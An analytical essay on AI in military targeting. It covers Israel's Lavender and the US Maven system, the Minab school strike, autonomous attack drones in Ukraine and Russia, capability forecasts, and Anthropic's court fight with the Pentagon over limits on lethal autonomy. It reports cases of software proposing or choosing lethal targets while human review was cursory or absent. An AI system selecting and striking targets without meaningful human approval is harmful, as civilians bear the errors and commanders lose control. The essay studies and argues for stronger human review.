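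In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army allowed officers early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The officers knew at the time that about 10% of the markings were errors.

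If that account is right, the check was nearly useless, and not only because it was rushed. It would catch a woman marked by mistake, but never a man whom the software had confused with a militant.

The Israeli military disputes the account. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to The Conversation. It also rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

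The army did use Lavender to help find suspects, but the quality of the review is still disputed. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own practice, while the military's reply describes what analysts must do, so both could be true. The explanation about confidence levels isn't very reassuring, because a commander who lowers the threshold adds doubtful names to the list before any reviewer sees it, and a reviewer who applies the same threshold will approve them.

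### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used target-proposing software on a larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and drafted plans of attack, according to a Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

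A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff can spend longer than that checking each target, because they can work in parallel and examine targets before a war starts. But the software reduces the number of people who look at each one. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a US Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than two thousand. Much of the work saved was presumably drudgery, but some of it may have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

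On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but its own early assessment indicated that an American strike hit the school, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen.

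The error fairly clearly began with American databases, which still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to the *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because the computer systems weren't connected. CNN's sources told Cohen that the databases contained warnings that target information was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school.

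The software's role in the strike is disputed. In The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, officials said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake probably reflected ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account. By September, however, officials involved in a Pentagon review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon responds that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. The review was still unpublished in late October.

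This dispute has limited bearing on Papperger's rule. If CNN's sources are right, people approved the strike, so there was a human in the loop whether software or an old list put the school forward. Time was short because commanders were in a hurry, and the information wasn't independent. Looking the site up again in the same database would have repeated the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

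The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked for civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the team for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, shrank from ten people to one. Nobody can know whether the full team would have spotted the school, but it had a better chance than one person did.

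### The case for the machine, and for review

Human judgment is far from perfect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. People can also rely too much on automation. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen in two accidents after automated identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

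Software may also be better than people at some of the work. People are bad at comparing thousands of satellite images to find a new wall, and software doesn't get tired. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the old map data was a preventable failure, and that an apparent lack of cross-checking against other sources made it worse. A program that compared recent pictures with the database might have saved the school.

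However, there is little evidence that such software already reduces civilian deaths. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and the software has surely improved since, but better recognition solves only part of the problem. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). A survivor said that he and two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander could not tell from that detection who was in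 it.

In an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi also examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians. But the military keeps secret which strikes used it, so he couldn't determine whether it reduced or increased that harm.

Human review can be improved, and the American military has tried. After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases. Analysts also receive more public information about nearby civilian activity. The West Point experiment suggests that review would also improve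 if reviewers recorded their own judgment before seeing the program's.

The *Vincennes* and Minab cases support a rule that lets either the person or the program stop a strike. If the program flags a civilian aircraft or an outdated file, a tired officer shouldn't be able to dismiss the warning. If a person has doubts, the strike shouldn't go ahead, whatever the program's confidence level. An army would miss some legitimate targets under this rule. The rule is compatible with Papperger's demand because the program would gain only the power to prevent a shot.

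### What a rule would have to require

Governments have already agreed on some of the aims. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls on states to reduce automation bias by training personnel. A UN negotiating text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias "as much as possible". An army could satisfy both texts with minimal training, such as a slide presentation.

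A stronger rule would start by requiring a reviewer to consult at least one recent source that the program had not used before approving a strike. It would also block any strike based on an expired file until somebody renewed the file. The commanders before Minab had a warning they could bypass, but a block would have forced somebody to look at the site again.

The rule would also have to limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour, based on trials of how long a proper check takes. Reviewers would train on the system they use, including its known mistakes, and retrain after major updates. They could refuse to approve a target without giving a reason, but an officer who overruled them would have to give one in writing. Defences as fast as StrikeShield would need separate treatment.

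None of this shows how many errors the reviewers catch, so the rule should require armies to measure that. Airport security services insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly plant wrong targets among the proposals, with the weapons disconnected, and count how many the reviewers approve.

Most of these duties would fall on armed forces. Rheinmetall can design a screen that shows the age of a picture and a launcher that stays locked until someone has consulted a second source, but its customers decide how many reviewers to employ and how many targets each must review in a night.

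## What machines can already do, and the forecast of exponential growth

Papperger told dpa that an army could already leave the final decision to AI, and that what is technically possible would grow exponentially over the next ten years. The best evidence on the first claim is from the war in Ukraine, although most of it comes from one of the two sides or from people who sell drones.

### Steering the last stretch

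Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone's nose. As the drone drops towards its target, hills and buildings block the signal, and the drone gets closer to the enemy's jammers, which are usually near whatever they protect. The picture therefore often freezes just before impact, when the pilot needs it most.

Software can take over a drone's final approach. The pilot flies close enough to see a tank, marks it on the screen and lets go of the controls. The program finds the marked shape in each new picture and steers to keep it in the centre until the drone hits it. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until they had marked the target. He wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible, but that armies hardly want it.

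A person chose the tank, so this drone is not an autonomous weapon system. But if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack during the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 km/h.

Ukraine tested this kind of guidance in 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended buying their products. It says that Ukrainian units already use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that a human still decides on each strike.

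The pass mark of at least two hits in three attempts was low. A drone that hits with probability p passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, so one that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78% of the time. The scenario the ministry describes also has no civilian cars, so it doesn't test whether the drone would avoid attacking them.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, which a jammer can't disrupt. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable keeps a human in the loop all the way to the target, so jamming doesn't inevitably lead to machines making the decisions.

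### Drones that choose

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, but it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

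*NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, gives the evidence for that conclusion. The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in this group was transmitting. This shows that nobody was steering them, but the same is true of older drones that fly to stored coordinates. The small Nvidia computer on board and its unencrypted files are better evidence. Ukrainian experts say the files included pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

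Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But only Ukrainian officials have described what the code does, and the wreckage they showed to reporters came from other drones. Their account is probably right, since a drone that only followed coordinates would have little use for these parts, but it relies heavily on the claims of one side in the war.

Evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is thinner. In about mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly switched drones to a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar and let them kill Russian soldiers without human oversight. The report became public only on 10 June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. The source is a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Tom's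 Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that, by his account, people later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Even if his account is accurate, those few hits fall short of his claim that everything will be dead.

Ukraine has since tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. She also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight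 over 48 hours partly to calibrate their cameras. His explanation is plausible because Russia loses more drones when it flies them by day, but he infers the purpose from the pattern of the flights.

Papperger's first claim is therefore correct. It would be correct even without these cases, because Rheinmetall's own SMArt 155 shell already picks out the tank it attacks. AI adds the ability to recognise a propane tank or a particular kind of lorry among many other things. According to Meduza, both armies have so far used this at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, concluded in September that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator.

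### Interceptors and swarms

Speed is the strongest argument for automating air defence. Russia's newer jet-powered attack drones fly at 500 to 600 km/h. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes an interceptor drone that Ukraine has tested against them. The operator clicks once on a target, and the interceptor flies to it, recognises it and steers into it. A human approves each strike, and a mistaken click is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken strike on a lorry, because an attack drone has nobody on board. By late September Ukraine was stopping 55% of the jet drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

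A swarm is a group of drones whose software divides up the work among them. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes drones that chose when and how to attack, though a person may still have chosen the target. Germany is at an earlier stage. Its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have linked a reconnaissance drone with Virtus, an attack drone made by the German start-up Stark, to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. They want a usable capability by 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions*.

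### Driverless vehicles at Eurosatory

Autonomy is much less advanced on the ground. Wolf von Dewitz, the dpa reporter who interviewed Papperger, published a second report from the fair on the same day, about driverless military vehicles (*Panzer ohne Personal*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung). Most of the vehicles are meant to clear mines, carry supplies or bring back the wounded, and some carry a gun or rockets, for instance to shoot down drones. The Estonian company Milrem showed a vehicle that weighs just under three tonnes loaded and reaches 20 km/h.

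Michael Masur, a manager at Renk, a German maker of tank gearboxes, told dpa that many of today's vehicles reach 30 km/h at most and that their batteries last for 30 to 60 minutes. At full speed, their total range is 15 to 30 km, including the return trip. Masur had a reason to mention the batteries, since he was promoting a rival diesel design, built with the Finnish company Patria, that could travel 500 to 1,000 km. But he also said that autonomy poses great challenges, even though it is part of what Renk wants to sell. He expects driverless battle tanks to come eventually, after a gradual increase in functions that assist the crew.

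Flying is easier for a machine than driving over land because there is little to bump into. A ground vehicle has to distinguish tall grass from a ditch hidden by grass. Ukrainian makers have still had some success. Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* reports that more than 70 vehicles from 50 manufacturers attempted an unfamiliar 10 km course under jamming, and most finished it. The organisers announced that result themselves, and a vehicle can finish such a course with a person steering it for much of the way. The result also doesn't show whether a vehicle could choose whom to shoot at.

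### From the test range to the battlefield

Two German figures show how much a weapon's performance depends on the opposition it faces. In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, put the hit probability of two new loitering munitions, Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, at over 90%, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. But in September 2026 hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* reported that the Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25% in combat.

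These figures are consistent because conditions on a range are easier than in combat. On a range, soldiers launch a working drone at a truck-sized target, and nobody jams it or shoots at it. In combat, some drones fail at launch, lose their way or never arrive. IMI, a German research group critical of the military, quotes Bloomberg's sources as saying that in Ukraine the HX-2 had trouble at launch and lost contact with its operators near the front because of jamming. The drones there also lacked the AI components that were supposed to let them fly without a pilot.

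With a 90% hit rate, one drone is usually enough, but with a 25% hit rate an army needs eight to have a 90% chance of at least one hit. If each attempt is independent, the chance that all eight miss is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The 25% figure is a minimum for planning, so the real rate could be higher.

Of the three drones in four that fail to hit their target, most probably end up in a field rather than striking the wrong thing. Even a high hit rate doesn't show whether the targets were lawful, which is much harder for an army to measure. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall. A more reliable one would have hit the propane tanks, and the attack would have been no more lawful and perhaps deadlier. Whether an army may attack a petrol station depends largely on who fills up there, which a program trained on pictures of military tanks cannot tell.

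Lawful selection also gets harder the longer a weapon searches. Even a program that mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one would pick five wrong targets a day on a road that carries 5,000 civilian vehicles daily.

Some experts argue the opposite, that armies should one day have to put AI in their weapons, Kramer reports. An unguided artillery shell hits whatever is below it, while a weapon with a camera could turn away from a bus. This is a good argument for replacing unguided shells, or for a program that can only cancel a strike, but it is weaker when the alternative is a drone whose pilot can also see the bus.

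### Exponential growth of what?

Papperger's second claim is impossible to test as he put it. "Exponential" describes the shape of a curve. To turn it into a forecast, one has to name a quantity and the time it takes to double. If C₀ is the quantity today and d is the doubling time, then after a time t it will be

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/d)

Over ten years, small differences in d make an enormous difference to the result.

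| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 | about 10 |
| 2 years | 5 | 32 |
| 1 year | 10 | 1,024 |
| 7 months | 17.1 | about 145,000 |

Even slow growth can be exponential. If battery capacity grew by 5% a year, it would double in about 14 years, and a vehicle that runs for 60 minutes today would run for 98 minutes in ten years. That would technically fit Papperger's forecast of exponential growth, but few generals would notice such a gradual change.

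The best case for rapid growth comes from general AI models such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The research group METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that after METR's 2026 update, the recent pace looked more like tenfold a year, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher concluded in March 2026 that a forecast made a month earlier was already much too conservative.

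*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark, gives a fairly similar result, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. The time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for the best model of June 2023 to about 38 hours for the best model of February 2026. The human working times are an AI model's estimates rather than measurements, so the 38-hour figure is less certain than the trend.

These curves can't reliably be extended over Papperger's ten years. Tenfold growth a year gives a factor of ten billion, while doubling every seven months gives 145,000, so a roughly twofold difference in doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of about 70,000. The curves are also based on a 50% success rate, on tasks where no enemy is concealing information. The models that produce these results run in data centres, whereas an attack drone is limited to a computer the size of a paperback. The more immediate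 effect on weapons is probably indirect, since engineers with good coding assistants can write and update guidance software faster.

### Numbers and prices

The use of AI guidance has grown very fast in places. The Ukrainian ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and its report in September, which means they doubled about every two and a half months. The ministry doesn't publish the number of strikes, so they could have increased from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply the strikes by about 10¹⁵, but Russia would run out of vehicles long before then. Growth of this kind levels off once most of the drones that can use the guidance have it. Production also has limits. Kryzhanivska reported that in August President Zelensky wanted Ukraine to go from more than 300 long-range drones a day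 to 1,000, which is less than two doublings and was still only an aim.

The price of onboard computing has already fallen so far that further cuts would change little. Nvidia's module costs a few hundred dollars, and some Russian systems use a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Nvidia doesn't sell its module in Russia, but resellers do, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) took this as a sign of how difficult it is to keep such parts from an adversary. The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone partly piloted by AI, costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If its computer costs $300, a free one would cut the drone's price by 5%.

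### The enemy adapts

Some of the capabilities that matter most in war may not grow exponentially, because the enemy is working to counter them. Russia launched 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026, and Ukraine says it stopped 7,225 of them, or 91%, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). These drones had long been among Russia's most effective weapons near the front. On Ukraine's figures, which it has a reason to overstate, Russia now has to launch eleven for each one that gets through. If Russia doubled its launches and Ukraine halved the share it misses, the same number would get through.

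This may already have happened to the Hornet, which carries 4.5 kg and was hitting Russian lorries in April. By early December a Ukrainian officer thought that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kg could no longer disrupt supplies, Kryzhanivska reports. Armies can similarly counter recognition software with nets, paint, smoke and wooden tanks, so a program that improves every month on last month's pictures can still fail when the enemy changes the paint.

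Testing doesn't get faster as the software improves. To be 95% confident that a program misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would have to show it about 3,000 without an error, and a major update could force them to start again. Simulations can help provide enough test cases, but they include only the tricks their designers thought of.

Armies also buy slowly, even when they hurry. The Bundeswehr signed contracts for the Virtus and HX-2 drones in February 2026 and let development, testing and preparation for service overlap. Both drones hit their targets with live warheads in November, but their qualification was still under way, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). A German brigade in Lithuania will be the first large unit to receive such drones, from 2027. Kohanets and Frolova report that five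 more batteries are due by 2029. By then, the abilities of a model that improved at the rate of one doubling every seven months would have doubled several more times. The contracts contain innovation clauses, however, so the drones' software may be much newer than their airframes.

### Rules about devices and rules about decisions

Papperger's forecast is too vague to support any particular date or level of danger. A weaker version is well founded: within a few years, software and cheap parts can turn a device into something its regulators didn't anticipate. A rule that restricted powerful military computers would not cover a $100 hobbyist's board. A rule that covered only drones without a radio link would include drones piloted by cable but exclude a drone that has an antenna and selects its own targets. A software update could also turn a drone that follows a marked tank into one that searches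 for tanks, without changing its appearance.

Rules about human decisions stay useful longer than rules about specific devices. A requirement that a person choose each vehicle before a drone attacks it would apply to a Molniya, to the FV-014 and to whatever replaces them. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines works in a similar way. It defines such a mine as one set off by a person's presence or touch, whatever the type of fuze, so a manufacturer can't escape the ban by replacing the pressure plate with a newer sensor. However, inspectors can count devices more easily than decisions, and an update that removes the human choice doesn't change the outside of the drone.

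## Why restraint by one company or one alliance may not last

If a software update can let a drone act without a human decision, restraint depends on nobody writing or installing that update. Papperger told dpa that neither Rheinmetall nor its NATO customers want to leave the last decision to AI. But he argued that this was not enough, because no company can set the limits and an enemy who let AI decide would put everyone else in difficulty.

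### What Rheinmetall rules out in writing

In its *Statement on controversial weapons and ammunition*, Rheinmetall says it does not develop, produce or sell anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, depleted uranium ammunition, or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and has no plans to. The statement also covers subsidiaries and joint ventures. The current text doesn't mention autonomous weapons or a human in the loop, though one would expect it to include the assurance Papperger gave dpa.

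The law already bars German companies from making most of the weapons on the list: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. By also giving up depleted uranium and white phosphorus, Rheinmetall has shown that a company can choose to go further than the law requires. No treaty bans depleted uranium, but giving it up was easy because German tank shells use tungsten instead. Giving up white phosphorus, which catches fire in air, was probably harder. Rheinmetall acquired products containing it when it bought the Spanish ammunition maker Expal Systems in 2023. It has since stopped making them and says it will permanently dismantle the plants.

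HENSOLDT, a German maker of radars and other sensors, has a similar list, which its *Statement on controversial weapons and ammunition* introduces with the words "In line with international standards". Such lists probably leave out autonomous weapons because they follow those standards, and no treaty defines an autonomous weapon the way one defines a cluster munition. Rheinmetall would have to write its own definition, and the obvious one would cover StrikeShield and SMArt 155.

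Papperger is right that even a well-drafted entry would bind only Rheinmetall, which could later delete it, and that an army wanting the excluded weapon could order it from another company. A manufacturer can also try to limit how customers use a product after they buy it, as an American software company did with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputes this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for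 Summary Judgment* (2026). The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. When he met Anthropic's executives on 24 February, he called their concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

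Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused, but for a different reason than Papperger. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI models are too unreliable to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, and he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. His objection to autonomous weapons could therefore lapse once the technology and oversight improved. Papperger's "ethical approach" has no such condition, at least as dpa reported it.

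On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received the label before. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work.

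### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official views on AI. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban and had written "we are very close here", even though it was treating the company as a suspected saboteur.

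On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free-speech claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk for which the law allows the government to blacklist a company.

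Both rulings remained in force in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

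Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Its supporters in court included retired senior officers and, in a personal capacity, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

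This is better evidence for Papperger's first premise than anything he told dpa. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. A complete victory in court would protect the company from retaliation without giving it a say over American weapons. If another vendor supplies an equally good model without the two exceptions, Anthropic's refusal mostly changes which vendor gets the contract.

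Still, the refusal wasn't futile. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to force it to supply the model, which would make little sense if he could have replaced Claude immediately. A company can at least cause delay while its product is clearly better.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, so it isn't obvious why Anthropic should decide how an army fights. Papperger should find this hard to dispute, since he said that no company can set the limits. But if a contract allows any lawful use, its only limits are those set by law, and no treaty or American statute specifically forbids autonomous weapons. A binding rule would change what such a contract permits without the need to renegotiate it.

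Rheinmetall can build a weapon whose recognition program has no connection to the trigger, an option Anthropic lacked. The customer couldn't remove that limit by ignoring a contract clause, though it could hire engineers to add the connection.

### Anduril, Palantir and Helsing

Other arms and software makers start from the same worry about the enemy and reach different conclusions.

Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the American drone and weapons maker Anduril, has argued in interviews that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. He sees no moral high ground in a landmine that cannot distinguish a school bus from a Russian tank. His argument, like the case against unguided shells, is weaker when the alternative is a drone with a human operator, which is what Papperger has in mind.

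The two companies are also partners. Rheinmetall (2025) announced that it was working with Anduril to develop and make the Barracuda, a family of large autonomous aircraft, for European customers, and advertised the "swarm capabilities" of its own drones. This is consistent with Papperger's position if a person still approves each strike, but his company is investing in technology that would make it easy to leave that person out.

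In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Nicholas Zamiska and Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, argue that somebody will build AI weapons in any case, that adversaries won't pause to debate it, and that what matters is who builds them and for what purpose. Karp shares Papperger's second premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants his side to build faster because the enemy won't wait, whereas Papperger wants a rule that the enemy has to keep as well. Which of them is right depends on whether such an enemy would ever keep such a rule.

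Helsing, the German maker of the HX-2 attack drone, presents its work as AI in the service of democracies. When it introduced the HX-2 in December 2024, it promised that a human operator could stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. With an operator only on the loop, the drone could strike without anyone's approval. Helsing also advertised that the drone can find and attack targets without a continuous data link, and without a link an operator cannot stop an attack. Papperger's promise is stricter if he means "human in the loop" in the usual sense.

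### What Rheinmetall would gain from a rule

A common rule would help Rheinmetall commercially. If human approval makes a weapon slower or more expensive to operate, a manufacturer that insists on it loses orders to one that doesn't, unless the law requires it of both. A rule would also help the company's reputation with investors, some of whom still hesitate to buy arms shares. And if a strike went wrong, the company would be more comfortable saying it had followed an international standard, for which the states that wrote it were responsible, than saying it had followed its own ethics.

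Papperger also says everything his company makes already complies with the rule he described, so a cynic might say he is asking for a limit that would barely affect it.

But these motives don't show that the argument is wrong. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on the gases that destroy the ozone layer. It was the largest producer of those gases and was working on substitutes, so it could expect to benefit from a ban. But the ozone layer was thinning, and the treaty that limited the gases worked.

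Papperger's interest matters more where people have to take his word. Outsiders can check whether an enemy would gain from automation without trusting him, but they can't look inside the FV-014 to see what it does when the radio link fails. On that point, a chief executive's assurance is weak evidence. A detailed published rule, which a customer or a court could hold the company to, would be better evidence than any statement of values.

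### Do NATO's armies want a human to decide?

Papperger's claim about his NATO customers may be true of the officers who buy from him, but it is much less certain for the alliance as a whole. The United States accounts for more than half of NATO's defence spending, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that choose their own targets. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth would not promise Anthropic that the Pentagon wouldn't field such weapons with Claude in them, though this doesn't prove that the Pentagon wants to.

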